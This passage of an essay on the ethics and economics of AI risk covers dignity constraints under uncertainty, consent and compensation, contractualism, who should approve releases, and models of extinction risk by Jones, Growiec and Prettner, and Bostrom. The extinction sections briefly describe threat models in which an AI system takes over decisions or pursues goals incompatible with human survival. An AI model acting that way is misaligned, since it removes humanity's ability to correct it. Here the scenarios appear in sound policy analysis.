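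Much of the AI Act's ban on manipulation fits her account. Manipulation is wrong mainly because it interferes with people's choices, and a regulator can explain this without the word "dignity".

Dignity can also be used to override a person's consent, which may be a problem. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf tossing", in which nightclub customers threw a man with dwarfism who wore protective clothing. The performer, Manuel Wackenheim, earned his living from the show and fought the ban, but the judges held that the show violated human dignity even though he had consented. A regulator who applied the same reasoning could ban a chatbot that insults adults at their own request. Anyone who thinks adults may decide such things for themselves will see this as a reason to distrust the concept of dignity.

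The concept of dignity is more useful where people cannot exercise autonomy or where their choices are not the issue. A care robot that mocks a patient with advanced dementia wrongs her, even though she may be unable to consent or refuse. The library score wrongs a tenant even if nobody has interfered with his choices, because one small failing lowers his standing everywhere. Macklin could reply that respect for persons covers both cases. If so, the choice of word matters little, but her argument still doesn't settle whether that respect can be outweighed.

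Her criticism suggests that regulators should prohibit specific practices, such as exploiting disability to sell things, because a rule against violating human dignity gives developers little guidance about what to avoid.

### An absolute limit and a small probability

Even a clearly worded constraint can guide a decision only when someone knows whether an act would violate it. AI developers rarely know this; at most, they know that a system might exploit someone and roughly how often.

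Philosophers have found it hard to say how a constraint should apply when a violation is uncertain. A constraint that forbids any risk of a violation forbids nearly everything, but one that applies only when a violation is certain forbids almost nothing. The obvious compromise is to forbid acts whose probability of a violation exceeds some threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, attacked this compromise with a story about two skiers, which Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. The sniper may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but not one who has no idea. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. The sniper may then shoot either one. But the chance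 that at least one of the two is innocent is:

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 15.4 per cent

Shooting both is therefore forbidden, although shooting each is allowed.

AI systems raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a shopping assistant has a one in a million chance each year, for each user, of exploiting that user's dementia or gambling addiction to sell things. A regulator regards such exploitation as a violation of dignity and forbids any deployment with more than a 1 per cent annual chance of causing at least one violation.

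| Users | Chance of at least one violation per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | Allowed |
| 10,000 | 0.995 per cent | Allowed |
| 11,000 | 1.09 per cent | Forbidden |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | Forbidden |

The assistant becomes unacceptable somewhere between 10,000 and 11,000 users, although no user is in more danger. If a hundred companies each deployed an identical copy to 10,000 users, every deployment would be acceptable, but the chance of at least one violation among them would be 63 per cent.

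Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect individuals, not groups. On this view, the sniper should consider each skier separately and may shoot both. By the same reasoning, a regulator should look at the risk to each user, which is one in a million however many users there are. This removes the arbitrary jump and the advantage of splitting a deployment. But with a billion users the assistant would exploit about 1,000 people a year, and a limit that doesn't take this total into account seems inadequate.

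Tarsney tries to show where a threshold could come from. Suppose you have a ticket to a big match but half remember promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If you promised, helping is the best outcome and going to the match is the worst; if you didn't, both outcomes fall in between, and the match is better only because it is more fun. Once the probability that you promised reaches 50 per cent, helping is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of outcome, and more likely to reach some. Choosing the match would then be irrational whatever your attitude to risk.

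Tarsney recognises that a limit of 50 per cent is far too lax for serious wrongs, and he presents it as a minimum to which stricter principles can be added. No judge, for example, should convict a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. His answer to the skiers case also has an odd result. He treats killing each skier as a separate choice, so the sniper may kill both with one bullet if she could also have shot them separately. But if the only possible shot would hit both, she may not take it, because there is then just one choice.

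The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes another approach, which gives a violation a very large but finite weight and caps how much benefits can count. Suppose the cap is 100 units and a violation counts for minus 1,000. No benefit can then justify a violation that is certain to happen, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. If the harms of separate violations are added together, the shopping assistant's expected harm reaches 100 units at 100,000 users, so serving more people than that could never be justified, however useful the assistant was. The approach also lets a regulator give graver wrongs a larger weight.

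The ceiling is hard to defend, however, because further benefits hardly count near it. Curing one more disease would add almost nothing to the case for a system that had already cured many. Tarsney also objects that trading violations against benefits loses much of what distinguishes a constraint from ordinary weighing. In *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017) try to keep more of that distinction. They propose that some risks to dignity are morally insignificant, so a Kantian may accept them for a material benefit without treating people as exchangeable for such benefits.

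Criminal justice suggests a more practical answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any court system will eventually imprison innocent people. Few people conclude that a country should have no courts, but a judge may not knowingly convict an innocent person, no matter how many crimes that would deter. This prohibition applies to what judges do on purpose, while rules of evidence and appeals limit the number of mistakes.

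A regulator could treat the shopping assistant in the same way. It could forbid the developer to train the assistant to exploit addiction, whatever the profits or the savings for other customers. For accidental exploitation, it could limit both the risk to each user and the total number of victims across all companies, and require the developer to keep looking for cases. The AI Act is stricter on one point, because its bans on manipulation and exploitation apply to a system's effects as well as its purpose. Under either rule, a developer that discovers from its records that the assistant is exploiting a particular customer has to stop it, because the harm is no longer just a small probability.

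## Risks imposed on people who did not agree to them

A ban on exploiting people does not settle how much accidental danger a developer may expose them to, especially if they gain nothing from its system. Comparing total benefits with total risks does not show who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the damage to health. The neighbours bear all the health risk but get only a small share of the benefit.

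In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. Or she can release the gas outside, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends the repairman and 10 if she releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. Few people would object to sending him if he volunteered.

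### Consent and compensation

A person actually consents to a risk if she knows about it, is free to refuse and agrees. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of use may have consented to some of its mistakes, but a patient whose hospital loses its records to attackers using the same model has not consented to that risk. A developer could not ask everyone who might be harmed in this way, and if it needed consent from all of them, any one of them could veto the release. Hansson points out that the same rule would let you stop me from driving in your town and let me stop you from heating your house with coal.

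Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions, for instance if they did not know their own place in society. The philosopher John Rawls argued that such people would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average welfare. For an AI system that helps almost everyone and kills a few, these rules can give opposite answers. Hansson concludes that nobody has shown what people with different attitudes to risk would agree on. If they all follow the same rule, that rule already determines the answer, and their agreement adds little.

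Compensation makes up for a harm with money or some other benefit. It is full if the victim ends up no worse off than she would have been without the harm. Nobody can fully compensate the dead, and even living victims may be impossible to identify. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to 5 of the 1,000 people exposed to them:

- One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors know who the victims are.
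- Another raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Researchers can detect the increase, but cannot tell which five patients would otherwise have stayed healthy.
- The last raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which looks the same as chance.

Fraud with AI often resembles the leukaemia case. If a new model makes scams more common, police statistics may show the increase, but few victims could prove that the scammer would have failed without the model.

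### Nozick on prohibiting or compensating

The definition of full compensation comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a line around her and asks whether others may cross it if they compensate her. If compensation were always enough, anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it. Nozick objects that people would then fear such attacks, and that paying the victims would not compensate everyone else who was afraid. Society therefore has a reason to prohibit frightening acts even when the attacker can pay.

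Acts that only might harm someone are harder for Nozick to judge, because most of them turn out to be harmless. He lets a society prohibit some of them for safety, but it must then compensate people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, if it forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, it should help with the cost of taxis. It owes nothing to someone it forbids to play Russian roulette on other people, because that ban does not put him at a disadvantage. On this view, a regulator that withholds a medical AI system to protect the public may owe compensation to clinics that have no good alternative.

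The hardest case for Nozick is a very small risk of death. The person who imposes it cannot compensate anyone it kills, but forbidding every such risk would mean forbidding driving. Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. Hansson notes that a cutoff fits badly with Nozick's view of rights, on which even stealing a pin is a violation. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both a cutoff and the alternative, a duty to compensate for every infringement.

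### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but he thinks good reasons can override it. He tries out a series of rules to find those reasons.

A rule that allows any risk with a greater benefit would let a factory endanger its neighbours for other people's profit. If the rule instead required the benefit to go to the person at risk, a resident could stop strangers from driving through her city, since their trips do nothing for her. The rule therefore has to allow for exchange, in which she accepts the danger from other drivers in return for their accepting the danger from her.

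Exchanges can also be indirect. Suppose you live near a factory that makes something you never buy, while one of its customers lives near a factory that makes something you do buy. Each of you bears a risk for the other's benefit. Hansson therefore considers allowing a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Under Hansson's final criterion, others may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. He requires fairness because a system could benefit everyone and still leave one class doing all the dangerous work, only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. Whoever imposes the risk has to justify exposing this particular person to it, and can't do so just by showing that the total benefit exceeds the total risk.

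Hansson calls the criterion preliminary. He does not say how large a share of the benefits is fair, and it is not obvious how much of society belongs to the system. A developer could argue that people who never use AI benefit from electricity, medicine and other risky technologies, so they should accept the risks of AI in return. If that argument worked, almost any new risk would meet the criterion. A regulator could avoid this by asking whether the new risk, with its accompanying benefits and protections, leaves the system fair to the people exposed to it.

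### Contractualism and a million children

Contractualism, developed mainly by Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every person it affects. People may object only on their own behalf and cannot add their complaints together, so Scanlon would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for millions of viewers to rescue one technician.

Contractualism has two versions for judging risky acts. Ex ante contractualism judges an act by each person's prospects beforehand, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death gives someone a complaint one thousandth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualism judges an act by what will eventually happen to people. If it is almost certain that someone will die, that person's complaint counts in full, even if nobody knows yet who it will be.

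The philosopher Johann Frick defended ex ante contractualism in 2015 with a case that Rüger retells in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). In this case, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of the available vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 0 |
| Uncertain | Each child separately has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | 1,000 |
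| Genetic | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 known children die because of their genes | 1,000 |

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each of the 1,000 known children loses a life worth 8 if the genetic vaccine is used, while each of the others loses only 2 if the paralysing vaccine is used. Both versions rank the paralysing vaccine above the genetic one because the stronger complaint takes priority, however many children have the weaker one.

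Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about whether to use the uncertain vaccine. It gives each child an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, compared with 8 for the paralysing vaccine, so every parent who thought only of her own child would choose it. Frick argues that doctors who used it could tell each child that they had done what was best for that child, given what they knew. Ex post contractualists choose the paralysing vaccine, because it is practically certain that at least one child will die from the virus if the doctors use the uncertain one.

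Frick's answer seems better in this case, since following the ex post answer would paralyse a million children, every one of whom had good reason to prefer the other vaccine. But Rüger shows that the same reasoning can lead to a much less attractive result. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them reinforced. You have to choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced boxes, whose splinters would permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce the value of their lives to 9.5.

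If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both versions of contractualism require you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in that box. Letting the villain shoot at it gives each hostage an expected value of about 9.62, versus 9.52 for the alternative, so ex ante contractualism requires you to let one person die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should make this difference. He argues that the ex ante version adds up small losses to different people, which contractualism was supposed to rule out.

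A defender of Frick can reply that all 26 hostages would ask you to take that option. This reply is less convincing if you could easily find out who is in danger. Otherwise, a developer could weaken its users' complaints by not checking which of them its chatbot is likely to harm. Frick answers that ignorance excuses a decision only if finding out would take more resources than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend.

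Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discounts complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know. On that view, a child whose genes make a vaccine useless seems to have a full complaint even if the doctors have lost the test results. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist.

### Compensation before and after the harm

Ordinary activities like flying are the hardest case for ex post contractualism. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes a case in which ten million people live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be injured. An injury such as losing an arm is much worse than losing the chance to fly, so ex post contractualism seems to forbid air travel, and with it much of modern life.

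Endörfer thinks compensation can solve this. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for a lost arm. If every victim is sure to get that much, no victim has a stronger complaint than the travellers, so the planes may fly.

Ex ante contractualism permits flying more easily but has trouble explaining why accident victims should get the $500,000. A one in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so a risk-neutral person would be just as happy with 50 cents in advance and nothing after an accident, and would prefer a dollar in advance. Endörfer considers it callous to tell Jeb, an Amish farmer who has lost an arm to falling debris, that he is owed nothing more because he already received a dollar.

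The ex ante view has a partial answer, since most people are cautious and would rather have the insurance. But even cautious people would take a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, and Jeb would then still get nothing for his injury. The better rule is to guarantee compensation after the harm, even if everyone would have accepted less beforehand.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are disguised ways of adding up harms, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

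### Two releases with the same totals

Suppose a general AI assistant gives each of a country's 300 million people a benefit worth $100 a year. It also exposes each of them to a 1 in 10 million annual chance of death from separate accidents, such as bad medical advice. The benefits total $30 billion a year, and 30 people die in an average year. At $13 million per statistical life, those deaths are valued at $390 million, so the assistant easily passes a cost-benefit test.

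The assistant also passes the ex ante test, because the risk to each person is valued at only $1.30. Hansson's criterion allows it too, provided that the arrangement is fair in other ways. Nozick's account is less clear, because few people would fear such a small risk, which counts against a ban, but the developer cannot compensate the 30 people who die. Ex post contractualism forbids the assistant, because no one loses more than $100 without it. If the assistant also saved the lives of 200 patients, both sides would have equally strong complaints, and Scanlon would let the larger number break the tie.

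Now suppose only 10 million subscribers benefit, by $3,000 each, while the risk still falls on all 300 million people, perhaps because criminals use the assistant to attack hospitals. The totals are the same as before, so the cost-benefit test gives the same result. But about 29 of the 30 people who die would not be subscribers.

Hansson's criterion rules out this release unless the other 290 million people get a fair share of the benefits, for instance through a tax on subscriptions that pays for hospital security. Ex post contractualism also rules it out. Ex ante contractualism permits it, since each subscriber would lose far more from a ban than the $1.30 that the risk costs anyone else. But it lets the non-subscribers insist on a precaution or payment that burdens nobody much. Paying each of them $1.30 would cost $377 million a year, little more than 1 per cent of the subscribers' gain.

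The payment would be affordable, but a family that had lost someone would still receive only $1.30. A regulator could reasonably also require the developer to set up a fund for victims and their families and to take precautions that protect people who never use the system. If the developer cannot pay for these out of a $30 billion benefit, the benefit is probably smaller than the developer claims.

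An average of 30 deaths a year from separate accidents would pose the same risk to each person as a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 300,000 people. The expected number of deaths is also the same, but in most years the attack would not happen and nobody would die. Endörfer suggests that ex post contractualists may discount harms that they do not expect to happen. Their view could then forbid the accident risk but allow the attack risk, although a society would find the attack much harder to survive. A victims' fund would not solve this problem, because compensation of $13 million for each death would total $3.9 trillion, more than any AI developer could pay.

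### Who may decide for the people at risk

A developer cannot ask everyone at risk, so somebody has to accept or refuse the risk on their behalf. At present, AI companies mostly make this decision themselves.

A developer earns money from releasing an AI system, while much of the danger falls on other people, and knowing the size of a risk does not give anyone the authority to accept it for them. The case for letting developers decide is that they know their systems best and can act quickly. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, acknowledges that developers have introduced safeguards without any legal obligation. Google also disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

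Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds above which a risk is intolerable, and to oversee how companies apply them. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also doubt that joint industry bodies are independent, because nearly all of these bodies' funding comes from the leading developers.

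Outside evaluators can check whether a developer's claims are true. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to draft the AI Action Plan, recommends a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers, somewhat as auditors do. Ball mentions METR and Apollo Research as early examples. Such organisations can hire specialists and respond to new dangers faster than most governments. However, they depend on developers for access, and when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the company could veto publication of the review. Even a fully independent evaluator can establish how large a risk is, but has no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

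A licensing agency could have that authority, and could stop a release before anyone got hurt. Ball objects to an agency modelled on the FDA, arguing that general-purpose AI poses too wide a range of risks for one body to understand, that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that affects the whole economy.

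The objection about scope is strong against a licence for every use of AI, but much weaker against one that covers only a few abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Political pressure is a danger for any regulator, and an agency can limit it by publishing its evidence and reasons. Concentrated power is the most serious objection, because officials who can refuse a licence could do so to favour particular companies or political views. Without an agency, however, a few companies hold the power to impose the risk. Ball could answer that competing companies restrain each other, but competition does little to protect people who are not customers, and attackers can choose the system with the weakest safeguards.

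An elected legislature has the best claim to decide for people who have not consented, because people who are not customers of AI companies can vote too. But it is slow, and a majority that benefits from AI might vote to put the danger on a minority. Future generations have no vote, and neither do people in other countries, whom a computer attack or a pandemic could easily reach.

A legislature could set the limits on risk and the rules for compensation, and leave an agency to apply them to individual models using evidence from outside evaluators. Courts could protect minorities, as Germany's Constitutional Court protected aircraft passengers in 2006 when it struck down a law that let the military shoot down hijacked planes. For risks that cross borders, governments would also need to agree on common limits, since no national legislature represents everyone at risk.

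### What the public would accept

Caputo and colleagues suggest finding out how much risk a society will tolerate either by inferring it from people's behaviour, as Starr did, or by surveying those affected. Behaviour is a poor guide to people's tolerance of AI risks, because they can choose whether to use a chatbot but not whether someone else uses one to attack their hospital.

In surveys, Americans mostly favour caution. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found in 2025 that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. About 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. In another 2025 survey, by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is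 proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

These answers show which policies people prefer, but not how much risk they would accept. Someone who wants AI to be "proven safe" might accept a 1 in 10 million chance of death or no risk at all. How much risk people accept also depends on the benefit. The Americans who told Anthropic they hope AI will cure diseases might accept more risk for a cure than for a faster way to write emails.

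Fischhoff and Slovic's 1978 study came closer to what a regulator needs, because it asked people what level of risk was acceptable for each technology. A similar survey about AI could describe the two releases above, with their probabilities, and ask people whether they would accept each one if they were subscribers and if they were not. If many people accepted the risk only as subscribers, a regulator could not treat customers' approval as everyone else's consent.

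## When the possible harm is human extinction

Surveys, elections and victims' funds all depend on people being alive after an accident. Some researchers fear that AI could leave no survivors. A system far more capable than humans might pursue goals incompatible with human survival, or someone might use it to make a weapon that kills everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists experts' estimates of the probability, which range from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) to above 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on advanced AI). These estimates can't be checked against past cases, because there are none.

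### What extinction changes

Most decisions about risk can be corrected. A regulator can withdraw a drug when side effects appear, and a developer can shut down an API. After extinction, nobody can correct the mistake or compensate anyone for it. A long record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be there to record a failure. Repeated risks also add up, so a society that accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

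Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that leaves survivors. But he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time.

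Philosophers disagree about whether those later lives count. On a person-affecting view, in the form relevant here, only the interests of people who already exist matter, so extinction is bad because it kills them. On an impersonal view, the people who would have lived afterwards matter too. People who agree on every fact about an AI system can therefore reach very different conclusions about when to deploy it, depending on which view they hold.

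Someone who tried to avoid the dispute by refusing to risk extinction, however large the benefit, would still have to decide how small a risk to ignore, as with any constraint. Several economists and philosophers have instead tried to weigh the risk against the benefits.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. If each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies, society should continue as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the expected loss of life.

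Jones values a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of extinction then costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption, less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should start using the AI. But as people grow richer, extra goods matter less to them and they would pay more to stay alive. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then costs the equivalent of 10 per cent of consumption, which cancels the gain.

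How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when:

c = e⁴ ≈ 55

Society would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a total risk of extinction of about one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, Jones's formula becomes v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when:

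c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

In that case society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Jones admits that he made up the yearly risk of 1 per cent. A yearly risk of 2 per cent would cost 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and society should then not use the AI at all under either assumption. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so they could reasonably accept more risk than richer people.

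In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people can expect to live 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Consumption grows 10 per cent a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth of 10 per cent and a life expectancy of 200 years |
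|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because it cannot lift anyone above the ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, on top of a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying. Halving that chance makes the rest of a life worth a third more, and that gain alone justifies a 25 per cent risk of losing everything.

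The case for accepting a high risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on medical benefits. If a developer promises only wealth, that can justify a risk of a few per cent at most, unless extra consumption stays unusually valuable as people get richer. Jones also points out that in his models, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should set a lower limit on the risk they accept.

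### What prevention is worth

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk before it decides whether to accept it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending is justified. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of them.

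In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best plan is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones counted only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of output.

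Nobody knows whether spending would reduce the risk that effectively, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of the economy to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. By his approximation, spending would not be worthwhile if it were only a fifth as effective as in the main case. The calculation supports paying for research into what reduces the risk, but it can't show that a particular safety programme is worth a tenth of the economy.

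Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity and whose well-being has a ceiling, as in Jones's stricter cases. The planner would pay a great deal to remove the risk of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer to give up transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. This result reverses only if well-being has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

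Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner allow for an extinction that comes long after deployment. An AI system might take over important decisions with good goals and then fail to correct them when circumstances change. They calculate the probability of disaster as:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start and p₄ that they go wrong later. If each is 50 per cent, the total risk is about 19 per cent, and a third of that comes from failures that develop later, which a developer would miss if it tested only for immediate dangers.

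If extinction would be delayed, the result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2 per cent a year, everything that happens more than 200 years from now makes up less than 2 per cent of the value of a steady stream of well-being. A planner using that rate could accept certain extinction in 200 years in exchange for a modest improvement today. Most people would reject that trade, which is a reason not to apply an ordinary discount rate to the survival of humanity.

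Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the real decision. They think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally high tolerance for such risks, so the decision may be much riskier than the planner's.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction risk a subject of academic study, reaches a very different conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a fatal disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. He reasons that about 170,000 people already die every day, and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

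These people can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

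x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

The limit depends heavily on the size of the medical gain. If people would live only 60 more years instead of 40, the condition becomes:

(1 − x) × 60 > 40

x < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33 per cent

A 33 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for 20 extra years of life is still higher than most people would expect to accept. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 67 per cent.

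Discounting future years lowers the highest acceptable risk, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, by Bostrom's formulas, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 expected years are worth about 33, so the limit falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between launching a system now and never launching it. Researchers may make it safer in the meantime, while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom looks for the moment when another year of safety work saves fewer people than die while waiting. In his simplest model, that moment comes when the risk has fallen to:

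(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the developer should launch once the risk falls to 19 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, or a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

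A short wait is best when safety work progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If a 50 per cent risk falls by only a hundredth of its current level each year, the developer should launch at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If it falls by nine tenths each year, a wait of less than two years is enough. The longest waits are justified when the risk starts high and safety work is slow but still useful.

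The pace of safety work will probably vary. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a system becomes capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on test results, so that a system can launch early if it passes but has to wait if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the tests.

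The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, but a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer system. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off usually favours an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor tend to have fewer years left. Someone who thinks 70 years make a full life would wait longer, because an early launch could deprive the young of years the old have already had. Bostrom rejects the idea that 70 years are enough, arguing that people would want to go on living if they stayed healthy.

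His waits are much too short because of a simplifying assumption that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people alive today are decades from death. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the same formula recommends launching once the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the wait is nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait is somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still years long.

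### Objections on behalf of people alive today

The limit of 97 per cent also assumes that living people have no other way to live much longer. If ordinary research or weaker AI systems had an even chance of giving them the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the limit would fall to 49 per cent. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait. Before a company cites longer lives as a reason to risk extinction, it should show that safer medical AI could not achieve them.

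The average also doesn't show who gains. If only a quarter of people received the treatments, average life expectancy would be 380 years and the rule would still accept a risk of 89 per cent, although three quarters of the population would bear that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom notes that his x could also stand for the share of people who die. Read that way, the rule would approve a launch that was certain to kill 90 per cent of humanity if the survivors lived 1,400 years, because the average would rise to 140, though few people would compare such a launch to surgery.

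People may also value each extra year of life less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He includes a mild form of this caution, which lengthens the best waiting times but doesn't change the overall pattern. Stronger caution has a larger effect. Someone who values 1,400 years only twice as much as 40 should accept at most a 50 per cent risk, and someone who values them only 10 per cent more should accept at most about 9 per cent. There is little evidence of how people would value such a long life, because nobody has ever been able to choose one.

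The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people care about things besides their own remaining years. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that an average person offered a life of 1,000 years in return for a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse would think the question absurd. People want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for those alive now. He expects people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, to be roughly balanced by concern for ageing parents, which favours haste. This leaves out people who, like Häggström, care about generations not yet born.

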